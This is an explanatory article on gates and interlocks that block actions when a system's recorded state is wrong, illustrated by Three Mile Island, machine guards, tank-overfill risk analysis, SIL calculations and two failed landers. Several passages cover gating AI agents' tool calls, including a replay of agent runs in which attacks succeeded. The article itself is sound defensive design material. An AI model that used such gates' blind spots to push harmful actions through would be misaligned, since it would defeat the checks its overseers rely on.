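# Execution boundaries and hard constraints in automated systems: blocking actions when the recorded state does not match reality

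## What it means to block an action on a false picture of the world

Automated systems act on a record of the world, called the recorded state. For a thermostat, this is a temperature reading, and for a bank's payment software, it is a ledger balance. For an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software tools, it is whatever the model has inferred from the text and data it receives. The recorded state usually matches reality closely enough that people don't think about the difference. When it doesn't, a correct rule can produce a harmful action. For example, a furnace can keep firing because the temperature sensor has fallen off the wall.

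One remedy is a mechanism that checks an action at the execution boundary and blocks it if the conditions for it do not hold. The execution boundary is the point at which a proposed action takes effect outside the system that proposed it, such as when a motor turns or money leaves an account. Railway signalling has used such mechanisms since the nineteenth century, and guards on factory machines commonly include a simple one.

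### A valve that received the order to close

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows what a false record can do. Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps in this type of reactor push water through the core to carry off heat, and a tank called the pressuriser keeps the water under enough pressure to stay liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opens when the pressure gets too high and should shut when it falls.

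At about 4 a.m. the plant lost the feedwater that takes heat away from the reactor. According to the preliminary chronology in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), compiled within eight days, the relief valve opened 3 to 6 seconds into the event, at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). By 15 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the valve should have closed. It stuck open, and coolant escaped through it until an operator isolated it about 2.3 hours later.

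For most of that time the control room staff thought the valve was shut, and according to a later NRC summary of the accident, their instruments indicated that it was. One of those instruments was a panel light. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the federal inquiry, found that the plant had installed the light after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, so it could not reveal whether the valve had failed to close.

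Two minutes in, with pressure down to 1,600 psi, the plant correctly and automatically started high-pressure injection, which uses emergency pumps to force water into the reactor. But the water level reading in the pressurizer rose fast and soon went off the top of its scale, while pockets of steam formed elsewhere in the cooling system. The operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They switched off one injection pump at about 4 minutes 30 seconds and a second at about 10 minutes 30 seconds. They restarted injection a minute or so later but ran it only intermittently, apparently still relying on the level reading. After an hour or more they also shut down the main circulation pumps to protect them from vibration damage, and the steam pockets prevented the water from circulating by itself. Between 1¾ and 2 hours after the start, the core began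 to heat up.

The recorded state (valve shut, reactor full) did not match the real state (valve open, reactor losing water). In the valve's case, this was because the panel displayed the command to close it as if it were the result. The same thing happened elsewhere in the plant that morning. Thirty seconds into the accident, all three auxiliary feedwater pumps were running at pressure but delivering no water, because the valves downstream were closed. Nobody opened them until the eighth minute. Whether a pump is running and whether water is arriving are separate facts, and an instrument that measures one does not establish the other.

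It was feasible to detect directly whether a relief valve was open. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers fitted acoustic sensors to six types of safety and relief valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. Depending on the type, the sound level was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. A signal of that size is hard to confuse with background noise, and it comes from the flowing steam, so it doesn't depend on the state of the control wiring.

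Other investigations blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained the fundamental causes. The Commission's view seems right, at least for anyone designing a safeguard. Cutting back the water injected into a reactor is reasonable when the reactor is full, but this one wasn't, and nothing between the operators' switches and the pumps checked whether it was.

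### The parts of a gate

The component that does this checking is a gate, which sits at the execution boundary and allows or refuses an action. Its parts are easier to see on a smaller machine, such as an industrial food mixer with a hinged guard over the blades and a switch on the hinge.

The record is the state of that switch, which lets a small current through when the guard is shut. The precondition, a statement about the world that must be true before the action may run, is "the guard is shut". The gate is a relay that passes the start signal only while the small current flows. The actuator, which turns the decision into a physical effect, is a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that connects the motor to its supply or cuts it off. The safe state, which the system enters when it may not continue, is a motor without power.

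If someone presses the start button with the guard up, no current flows through the hinge switch, the relay stays open, and the motor does not start. If someone lifts the guard while the mixer is running, the current stops and the contactor disconnects the motor.

A problem with any of these parts can make the whole arrangement fail. If a worker in a hurry tapes the hinge switch down, the record shows the guard as shut when it is open. If the contacts inside the contactor weld together, the motor keeps running after the relay has cut out. Even when every component works, the safe state may be badly chosen. Blades coast for a while after the power goes, so a hand can reach them before they stop. As at Three Mile Island, the mistake is to confuse a command, here cutting the power, with its intended result, which is that the blades are still. Some machines therefore keep the guard locked until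 a timer runs out or a rotation detector shows that the moving parts have stopped.

Taping a switch is common enough to have influenced the standards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on interlocking devices for guards, covers how to design and select these devices whatever their energy source, including how to make them harder to defeat in foreseeable ways. Many accident summaries involving these devices describe an operator who deliberately bypassed one.

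### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

A gate in physical equipment goes by the name of interlock, and the mixer has an electrical one, built from switches and relays.

A mechanical interlock uses physical parts that block one another. On some electric kilns, a single key serves both the power switch and the door. The switch holds the key while the power is on. Turning the power off releases the key, which then opens the door, and a plunger stops anyone from turning the power back on while the key is out of the switch. The key's position serves as the record, without any sensor, but it is no longer a reliable record once somebody cuts a duplicate key.

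In a software interlock, a program reads the sensors and decides whether to allow an action. The program usually runs on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer. It can test preconditions that would be awkward to check with relays, such as whether the water in a reactor is at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at the current pressure. That test requires several readings and a calculation, and an error in any of them gives the interlock a false record of the reactor's state.

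### When the check cannot run

Eventually a wire breaks or a sensor fails, and the gate cannot complete its check. A gate is fail-closed if it then refuses the action and fail-open if it allows it. The mixer is fail-closed against a broken wire, because a broken wire stops the current just as an open guard does. With much the same parts, the designer could have wired the switch so that current flowed only when the guard was open. A broken wire would then have had the same effect as a shut guard, and the mixer would have started. A gate that is fail-closed against one fault can be fail-open against another. In the fail-closed mixer, for example, a short circuit between the two wires still has the same effect as a shut guard.

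"Fail closed" here means refusing an action, though valve engineers use it for a valve that physically shuts when it loses power. The effect of refusing depends on the action. Refusing to start a mixer leaves the machine off, while refusing to switch off a reactor's emergency cooling leaves the pumps on. A security door that refuses to open when its electronics fail keeps thieves out, but it also traps people inside during a fire.

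### False permits and false blocks

A gate can give the wrong answer even when all its components work. A false permit is a harmful action that the gate lets through, and a false block is a sound action that it refuses. Reducing one often increases the other, as the NRC found within weeks of the accident.

*Bulletin 79-05A* told the operators of plants with the same make of reactor to write new conditions into their procedures. Once low pressure had automatically started high-pressure injection, it had to stay on until one of two things was true:

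- both low-pressure injection pumps were running, each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes; or
- high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the water in all the pipes to and from the reactor was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the existing pressure.

If that 50-degree margin could not be kept up after the pumps stopped, operators had to start them again.

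The chronology of the accident that inspired these preconditions shows that a gate enforcing them, with working instruments, would have blocked both shutdowns. Both routes take at least 20 minutes, but the operators stopped the first pump after it had run for about two and a half minutes and the second after about eight and a half. By the sixth minute the water was flashing into steam at 584 degrees, so it had no margin below boiling, let alone 50 degrees.

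The same bulletin said, without qualification, that operators should not override the automatic actions of safety equipment. Sixteen days later, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases where keeping the equipment running would itself make the plant unsafe. For example, operators should shut off high-pressure injection if it threatens the integrity of the reactor vessel. The bulletin also required the vessel's pressure and temperature limits to cap how long injection ran and how far the water cooled below the 50-degree margin. The original rule was a good guard against the kind of false permit that had just wrecked a reactor, but taken literally, it would also have forbidden operators from protecting the vessel, a false block that could have had serious consequences.

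### Blocks, warnings, review and monitoring

The NRC's conditions were instructions to people, although they resemble the specification of a gate. The bulletins put them into operating procedures and training but did not call for a device to keep the injection pumps on, so an operator who misread the situation could still have switched the pumps off.

A hard constraint is a rule that the mechanism itself enforces, so the system proposing the action cannot outweigh or ignore it. The mixer's guard switch imposes one by keeping power from the motor while the guard is up, however far production has fallen behind. An instruction telling an AI agent never to delete files is not a hard constraint if the agent decides whether to comply. A hard constraint may still have an override, an authorised way to proceed despite a refusal, such as a key that a maintenance supervisor holds. The exception in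 *Bulletin 79-05B* serves a similar purpose for a written rule.

Other safeguards differ from a hard constraint in when they act and in who can set them aside.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Who can set it aside | On the mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Before the action takes effect | Only someone with an authorised override | The motor gets no power while the guard is up |
| Soft warning | Before the action takes effect | Whoever sees it, by dismissing it | A display reads "Guard open. Continue?" |
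| Human review | Before the action takes effect, which waits for a decision | The reviewer, by approving | A supervisor looks at the guard and releases the start |
| After-the-fact monitoring | Once the action has taken effect | Whoever receives the alarm, by ignoring it | A log records a start with the guard up |

Monitoring can limit the damage and help prevent a repeat, but it comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. It also works only if the fault leaves a trace. An action that takes effect wrongly and raises no error is a silent failure, and the mixer with the taped switch will produce one every time, because the log will show that the guard was shut.

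A human reviewer who approves an action from a screen often sees the same recorded state as the system that proposed it, so a false record can mislead both. Inspecting the machine in person gives the reviewer information that the gate lacks. At Three Mile Island, an automatic system was doing the right thing, but skilled operators relied on a misleading control panel and turned it off.

### What a gate cannot stop

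A gate stops only what its preconditions cover. At Three Mile Island, a pump started automatically and moved highly radioactive water from the stuck valve out of the containment building and into an auxiliary building, where some of it overflowed onto the floor. The NRC identified this water as the principal source of the radioactive gases that escaped from the site. The containment could isolate itself, but the start of high-pressure injection did not trigger isolation. After the accident, *Bulletin 79-05A* told plants to make emergency injection trigger isolation of every line that core cooling did not need. It also told them to list the systems that could carry radioactive fluids out of the building and to report whether each had an interlock to prevent transfer when radiation readings were high.

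The timing of the check also matters. If the mixer's relay tested the guard only when someone pressed the start button, the motor would keep running even if the guard came up a second later. This would be a stale check, which was correct when made but no longer holds when the action takes effect.

The gate's physical parts need scrutiny too. After the accident, the NRC required that plants be able to close the block valve, a second valve that isolates a stuck-open relief valve. The block valve has to work once the relief valve has failed, but when the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* examined how reliable these valves were, an industry programme had tested the relief valves extensively and the block valves only to a limited extent.

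A gate relies on its own record, which may be wrong. How often it is wrong varies greatly by setting. In the mid-1980s, NRC staff searched a database of incident reports from nuclear plants and concluded that indicators showing a shut valve as open, or an open one as shut, were too infrequent to justify relying only on indicators at the valve itself. So a gate that reads a remote position indicator will be right nearly all the time. But a low average error rate is not very reassuring when the indicator and the valve can fail in a way that hides the fault, as happened with the light at Three Mile Island.

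Suppose the plant had had a gate on the injection pumps in 1979, with the precondition that the operators were apparently using, a high water level in the pressurizer. The reading was high, so the gate would have let the operators turn off the cooling. When they turned off the first pump, the level was rising but the pressure was falling. *Bulletin 79-05A* later told operators to stop relying on the level alone and to look at the pressure and other measurements as well.

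## Deciding which actions to block and how reliable the block must be

Blocks cost money to build and test, and they sometimes stop valid actions, so designers don't put one on every action. Instead, the designer lists the actions the system can take and works out what each would do if the recorded state were wrong. The designer then rates each outcome by how harmful it is, how easily it can be reversed and how much time is left to intervene, and chooses a block, a soft warning, human review or no safeguard. For each block, the designer also calculates how often it can be allowed to fail.

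A petrol storage tank can illustrate the whole procedure. In December 2005 a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed during filling, and about 300 tonnes of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. British regulators and fuel companies then wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which gives detailed guidance on preventing a repeat.

### Listing the actions and assuming the record is wrong

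For the tank, the list includes opening the inlet valve, starting the pump and switching the flow to another tank. It should also include continuing to fill, which is what makes tanks overflow but is easy to miss because nobody issues a command for it.

The designer then assumes that the record behind each action is false and works out what would happen. Many of the causes of overflow in the British guidance are false records: a failed level gauge, a bad calibration, a miscalculation of the space left in the tank, or petrol flowing into a different tank from the one the operator intended. Each needs its own check. A second level sensor on the intended tank would catch a stuck gauge there, but it would not detect petrol flowing into another tank. The people who fill the tanks need to help list these causes. Britain's safety regulator commissioned a review of a sample of companies' analyses,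 which found that the lists of causes were incomplete, so the companies may have underestimated how often they would need their protection.

In software, the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it is applied to. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a classifier for the tool calls of AI agents. It starts from the broadest effect a tool can have and lowers the rating only when the call matches a rule for a specific, safer form. A database query does not get a lower rating just because it begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, since it may call a function that changes something. The classifier treats unclassified tools as irreversible.

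The list of actions to block can include some that only read data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have paused the harmful action in 18 of the 29. Their own gate would have paused it in all 29, and the harmless runs would have needed 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. The gate would have paused the other 11 harmful actions only because it treats a web page request as a possible leak, which is reasonable because the address in a request can carry private data out.

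### Rating harm, reversibility and time

Harm ratings can be badly wrong when nobody has seen the worst case. Before the Buncefield explosion, an analyst might well have assumed that an overflowing petrol tank would cause a fire and at most one death on the site. Under the later guidance, analysts assume that an explosion kills everyone within 250 metres of the tank wall, except people in buildings made to withstand it. In software, who else the action reaches matters in the way that distance does here. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) presents a severity scale for AI agents that accounts for whether an effect stays within the user's own files or reaches other people, and whether it gives someone lasting access.

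For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
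| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command guarantees none of these. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's change in all four test files. A more careful procedure that merged the versions kept that change. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

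The researchers chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. The class labels are also uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's draft register, and 67 were higher. A designer should therefore treat a published label as a first guess and test the recovery on the actual system.

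Reversibility can't replace a harm rating either, because people may suffer before anyone reverses the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action on both, from reading data to creating further agents. It rates blocking a bank card as only partially reversible. The bank can unblock the card in seconds, but the customer may already have missed a train.

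The time left to intervene depends on how fast the harm develops and how quickly people respond. In the British guidance, an operator's response consists of noticing the problem, working out what to do and doing it. The gap between the alarm level and the overflow level has to cover the worst combination of filling rate and response time. A slow-filling tank with a distant, hand-operated valve can need a larger gap than a faster-filling tank whose valve the operator can close from the control room. Walking through the task with the operators gives a minimum response time. The designer must then add time for confusion and hesitation, including reluctance to stop a delivery and face criticism for it later.

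### Choosing between a block, a warning, review and nothing

*AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts AI agents' tool calls, can give a verdict of block, warn, review or allow. In its formal definitions, both "allow" and "warn" let the action run. A warning is therefore suitable only where the designer could accept the outcome if the person dismissed the warning.

Leaving an action unrestricted makes sense when it is harmless, or when its harm is minor and someone has shown that recovery works. Review makes sense for serious harm if there is time for it and the reviewer can find out something the system doesn't know. A block is the best choice when the harm is serious and either hard to undo or too fast for a person to stop, and a machine can check the precondition. If no machine can check it and there is no time for review, the only option left is to remove the system's ability to perform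 the action.

For the tank, the system can issue a warning when the transfer is nearly finished and send a change of destination to a supervisor for review. But an interlock should block filling past the safe level by closing the inlet valve.

### Layer of protection analysis

The next question is how reliable that interlock has to be. In the process industries, companies often answer it with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The method starts from how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it:

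*frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × probability that the conditions for harm are present × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …*

The analyst does this for each cause, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. If the total exceeds the target, the gap determines how low a new safeguard's failure probability must be, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains.

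Suppose the tank's ordinary control system lets the level run too high once every ten years. That is about the best an analyst may assume. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, and in the edition from IEC (2003) a control system built outside the standard gets credit for no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or one in about 11 years. Suppose also that an operator fails to respond properly to a separate high-level alarm one time in ten, and that one overflow in ten leads to a fatal explosion. Then:

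*0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year*

This is one fatal explosion in 1,000 years. If the company's target is one in 100,000 years, the interlock may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

The target depends heavily on how many people could die. In the risk matrix of the British guidance, a scenario that kills one person is "broadly acceptable" if its frequency is below one in 100,000 years. The threshold is one in a million years for two to ten deaths and one in ten million years for 11 to 50. Above those thresholds, a company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the explosion could kill five people instead of one, meeting the stricter threshold would require an interlock ten times as reliable, and it might be cheaper to move their office.

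The one-in-ten chance of a fatal explosion is invented for this example, and real analyses contain similar guesses. The guidance omits standard values for factors such as the weather because people tend to copy published numbers without their caveats. A LOPA result is probably best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Under the guidance, a safeguard counts as a layer if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time, so a level sensor with an alarm is only part of a layer, which must also include the person or device that closes the valve. An alarm driven by the tank's main gauge does not count as a layer against a failure of that gauge. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that control and safety systems are no longer independent once cyberattacks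 count as a cause of failure. Where layers depend on each other, analysts can instead use a fault tree, which maps how combinations of failures lead to the accident.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers express the required reliability as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 uses them too. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it. These are the bands, from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop guide by an industry group:

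| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A value on a boundary belongs to the lower level, so a PFD of exactly 0.01 is SIL 1. "Rarely" usually means less than once a year, according to a glossary by the instrument maker PR electronics. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standards set the levels by dangerous failures per hour instead.

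The tank's interlock needs a PFD of 0.01 or better, so the company would specify SIL 2. According to the British guidance, an overfill prevention system that includes an operator is unlikely to rate above SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the interlock will almost certainly have to close the valve without an operator.

Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, where reasonably practicable, because it is so hard to achieve and maintain. They should first consider making the process inherently safer or adding other protection layers.

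### Calculating the failure probability of a single channel

A channel is one complete path through a part of the system, such as a single shut-off valve with no backup. The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected: the valve can no longer close, and nothing reveals this until a test or a real emergency. For a single channel:

*PFD = (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2*

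The short formula divides by two because it averages the probability of failure over the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the probability that the valve has failed is roughly zero. It rises almost in a straight line to the failure rate multiplied by the test interval just before the next test, so the average is half of that. The full formula in IEC 61508 also includes repair time, which makes little difference when repairs are quick. The short formula assumes each test finds every fault.

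Take a valve with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with a yearly test:

*PFD = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0088*

This is SIL 2. If the company tests the valve every two years instead, the PFD doubles to about 0.0175, which is SIL 1. A manager who postpones the test to save money therefore halves the protection, even though the equipment is the same.

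If a demand arises once every ten years, the valve tested yearly will fail when needed about 0.1 × 0.0088 times a year, or once in 1,140 years. In the tank example, the operator's response to the alarm prevents nine out of ten of those demands from reaching the interlock, and only one overflow in ten is fatal. That gives one fatal explosion in about 114,000 years, just inside the target. Testing every two years gives one in about 57,000 years, which misses the target.

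The calculation so far covers only the valve, but the SIL applies to the whole function, including the sensor and the logic that connects them. The 61508 Association's worked example of a pressure trip uses a failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a valve assembly and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a pressure sensor. One of each, tested yearly, would have PFDs of about 0.0092 and 0.0022. The sum is 0.0114, so the function reaches only SIL 1 even though each part qualifies for SIL 2.

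One remedy is to fit a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow. The Association puts the probability of both failing at 0.00105, about ten times what it would be if they failed independently (around 0.0001), mainly because it assumes that a tenth of failures have a cause that affects both valves. The second valve still makes a failure to stop the flow much less likely.

### Limits in software and finance

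Software and finance companies usually set their limits without such a failure rate. They cap the size of an action based on the loss they can bear and the size of normal activity.

A price band blocks an order priced too far from recent trades. If a faulty data feed shows a $100 share at $10, a program may offer to sell at $10, and a band of 10 per cent will block the order. An exposure cap limits the total value of a firm's positions. A firm that can survive a loss of $10 million, and thinks prices could move 5 per cent before it closed its positions, might cap them at $200 million.

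A deletion limit can protect data when a program acts on a wrong record. For example, a nightly program might delete any account missing from a list of current customers, normally about 200 accounts out of a million. If the list arrives empty one night, the program will try to delete every account. A limit of 1,000 deletions prevents this, whatever went wrong with the list. The limit should apply to the whole night's total, because otherwise the program could delete all the accounts in batches small enough to pass.

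These limits cap the damage from each mistake, but they don't catch every false record. A list that wrongly omits 500 customers would get through. The tank calculation instead estimates how often an accident will happen. A bank or a web company rarely has good figures for how often its data will be wrong in some new way, so capping the damage is usually more practical. This approach assumes that the code enforcing the limit works.

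### Whether software has a failure rate

Engineers can count how often valves corrode and stick, but a program doesn't wear out. If it contains a mistake, it will fail every time the same conditions arise. A yearly test that misses those conditions will keep missing them, and a backup copy of the program has the same mistake. One view is that any SIL for software is therefore meaningless, because software has no failure rate to put into the PFD formula.

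Much of the objection appears in the standards themselves. The introduction to a draft of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or code. Instead of a calculated rate, the standard requires development practices covering areas such as programming languages, coding rules, code analysis, testing and change control. These practices become more demanding as the required "systematic capability" rises. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim to have achieved the target failure probability.

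Requiring certain development methods is a sensible way to get careful software, but a safety integrity level (SIL) is much weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a valve. IEC acknowledges that the requirements rest on industrial experience and judgement. Software qualifies as SIL 2 because people built it in the required way, which doesn't measure how often it fails.

This approach is even harder to apply to AI software. A draft posted by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard unchanged to one class of AI algorithms and adds the requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for a second class. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

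Some statisticians argue that software failures can have a probability. Even a deterministic program has some chance of failing in the next situation it meets, because the situations themselves are not deterministic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) models failures this way and calculates the most pessimistic prediction consistent with a range of starting assumptions.

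If tests are independent and resemble real demands, about 300 in a row without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.01. Reaching the same confidence that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests, and below 0.0001 about 30,000. If one test fails, showing that the PFD is below 0.01 takes more than 470 tests in total. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. They also found that when test results may be correlated, a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few failures.

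Testing can therefore support a SIL 2 claim for the software in the tank's interlock, if the tests are realistic. The demands would have to be simulated, because 300 real ones would take 3,000 years at a rate of one every ten years.

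## Checking that the recorded state matches the world

Even with flawless software, the tank's interlock will leave the valve open when the tank is full if the level sensor reads half empty. Designers therefore add checks on the record. They can measure the result of a command, limit how far and how fast a reading can change, reject old data, compare several sensors, or check the record against another source. Each check misses some errors, so the choice depends on how the record is likely to go wrong.

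### Reading the result of a command

The panel light at Three Mile Island showed only what the valve had been commanded to do. A more reliable check measures what the command was supposed to achieve. For a valve, the sensor could be a switch that moves with the valve's stem or a flow meter in the pipe. The flow meter is better if the precondition concerns flow, because the stem can still move after the disc on its end has broken off. Similarly, a payment program can look for the payment in the bank's records instead of relying on the bank's reply that it accepted the request.

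Comparing the recorded state with a reading catches commands that got lost or had no effect, but it misses these failures if the reading doesn't come from the thing itself. Some devices return the last position they were ordered to move to. A database can also return data from a copy that hasn't caught up with the original.

Results can arrive late, too. Suppose a program pays a supplier $5,000, finds no payment on the account after ten seconds and pays again. If the first payment was only slow, the supplier gets $10,000. The program should be able to record a payment as "unknown" as well as "made" or "not made", and the gate should refuse a second payment while the first is unknown. Alternatively, if the bank discards requests that repeat a reference number, the program can use the same number for both requests.

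### Range and rate-of-change limits

A range limit rejects values that the real quantity can't have, and a rate-of-change limit rejects changes that are too fast. For example, suppose a petrol tank is 15 metres high, has a floor area of 500 square metres, and is filling at 600 cubic metres an hour. The level must lie between 0 and 15 metres and should rise by 1.2 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres a minute. A reading of −3 metres fails the range limit, and a jump from 6 metres to 9 metres in one minute fails the rate limit.

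A gauge stuck at 6 metres passes both checks, because 6 metres is a possible level and a constant reading never jumps. This is the most dangerous fault on a filling tank, and the gauge at Buncefield stuck about three hours before the explosion. A minimum rate of rise would catch it. The level in this tank should rise by 20 centimetres every ten minutes while the pump is running, so the interlock could close the valve if the gauge shows a rise of less than 10 centimetres in that time. The same rule would stop a transfer if the petrol was going into the wrong tank, since the level in the intended one wouldn't rise.

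Slow drift is harder to catch. A gauge that reads one centimetre lower each week stays inside every limit until the error is large. Tighter limits would catch the drift sooner but also reject more correct readings.

### Two landers and the limits of plausibility

Range and rate limits are plausibility checks, which compare a reading with what the designer thinks is possible or likely. One spacecraft crashed because it lacked such a check, and a check of this kind caused another to crash.

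On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), was descending towards Mars. When its parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, this led to a large error in the software's estimate of the lander's attitude, or which way it was pointing. The inquiry put the error at about 165 degrees, so the software recorded the lander as almost upside down.

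The radar then started to measure the distance to the ground, with no sign of a fault. To convert a slanting distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle from the vertical. Cosines are negative for angles between 90 and 180 degrees, so for a true height of 4 kilometres, the result would have been roughly:

*4 km × cos 165° ≈ −3.9 km*

Nothing on board checked whether the height was above zero. The software did compare the radar with the inertial unit, and it correctly found a mismatch for more than five seconds. But the designers had reasoned that the lander couldn't land without its radar, so after a delay the software used the radar data anyway, without checking whether its attitude estimate was wrong.

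Because the recorded height was below ground, the computer released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. It also switched on the equipment meant for use on the surface. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and, by ESA's estimate, hit the ground at 540 kilometres an hour. The inquiry thought the craft could still have landed safely after the attitude error if other checks had been in place, according to BBC's *Schiaparelli*.

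A rule that height can't be negative would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the attitude was the cause. A limit on the attitude would probably have been more useful, because a lander hanging steadily from a parachute isn't upside down. The control software also had little to compare the readings with. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) lists one inertial unit, one radar, and landing accelerometers that the software did not use.

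Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023 after its plausibility check rejected a correct altitude reading. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace found that the software treated the gap between the measured and estimated altitudes as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's data from then on. The lander continued on its estimated altitude, which reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up, according to SpaceNews. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

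According to ispace, the filter was there to keep the lander stable if a hardware fault produced a wrong altitude. But an altimeter measures the distance between the lander and the ground, so its reading can rise by 3 kilometres in a few moments if the ground drops away beneath the lander, even though the lander itself can't climb that fast.

Such a filter is more trustworthy on some routes than on others. Suppose a faulty altimeter produces a jump of this size in one landing out of 100. Over flat ground, any such jump is almost certainly a fault. On a route across a 3-kilometre cliff, a real jump happens on every landing, so a jump at the cliff is far more likely to be real than a fault. ispace had changed the landing site during development, and a limit that was reasonable for the old route was wrong for the new one. Digital Trends called the change a complicating factor, and ispace's earlier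 simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach.

A plausibility check can be wrong because the expectation behind it is itself a recorded state. When a reading and an estimate disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is false. Hakuto-R's software always rejected the reading, and so discarded the only data that could have corrected the estimate.

The software can safely refuse to use an impossible reading, such as a negative height above the ground. If a reading is only surprising, such as a sudden rise in height, the software can set it aside for a moment and then accept it again if later readings agree with one another and change as the lander's speed predicts. A broken sensor can also be consistently wrong, so it is better still to have a terrain map or a second instrument to compare with.

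Designers should also be careful about cutting off a sensor. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a software error made its two inertial reference units shut themselves down and the main computer read diagnostic output as flight data. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that no sensor be allowed to "stop sending best-effort data". A sensor can mark a reading as doubtful and still send it, so that the receiving software can weight it accordingly.

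### Age limits on data

A reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it and wrong by the time a program uses it. An age limit rejects data older than a set time. The designer can work out the limit from how fast the real quantity can change:

*maximum age = (safety margin / fastest rate of change) − time the action takes*

Suppose the tank's interlock starts to close the valve when the petrol is 30 centimetres from overflowing. The level rises by 2 centimetres a minute, so the tank would overflow in 15 minutes. If the valve takes 5 minutes to close, the level reading can be at most 10 minutes old. In practice the designer would choose a much shorter limit to allow for other delays.

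Age limits catch broken network links and programs that have stopped updating, but only if the timestamp shows when the measurement was taken. Sensor readings often pass through a gateway, a small computer that forwards them to the control system. If the gateway stamps each message with the time of sending, it can keep repeating a failed sensor's last value, and the value will always look new. The sensor should add the timestamp itself, along with a counter that increases with each measurement.

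Some sensors save bandwidth by sending a message only when the value changes. If no message arrives, the value may be unchanged or the sensor may have failed. The system can tell which if the sensor also sends a regular "still working" message.

An age limit doesn't catch a stuck gauge that produces a new but wrong reading every second. It also doesn't catch changes that happen after the check, which can make the result outdated even if the data was fresh when checked.

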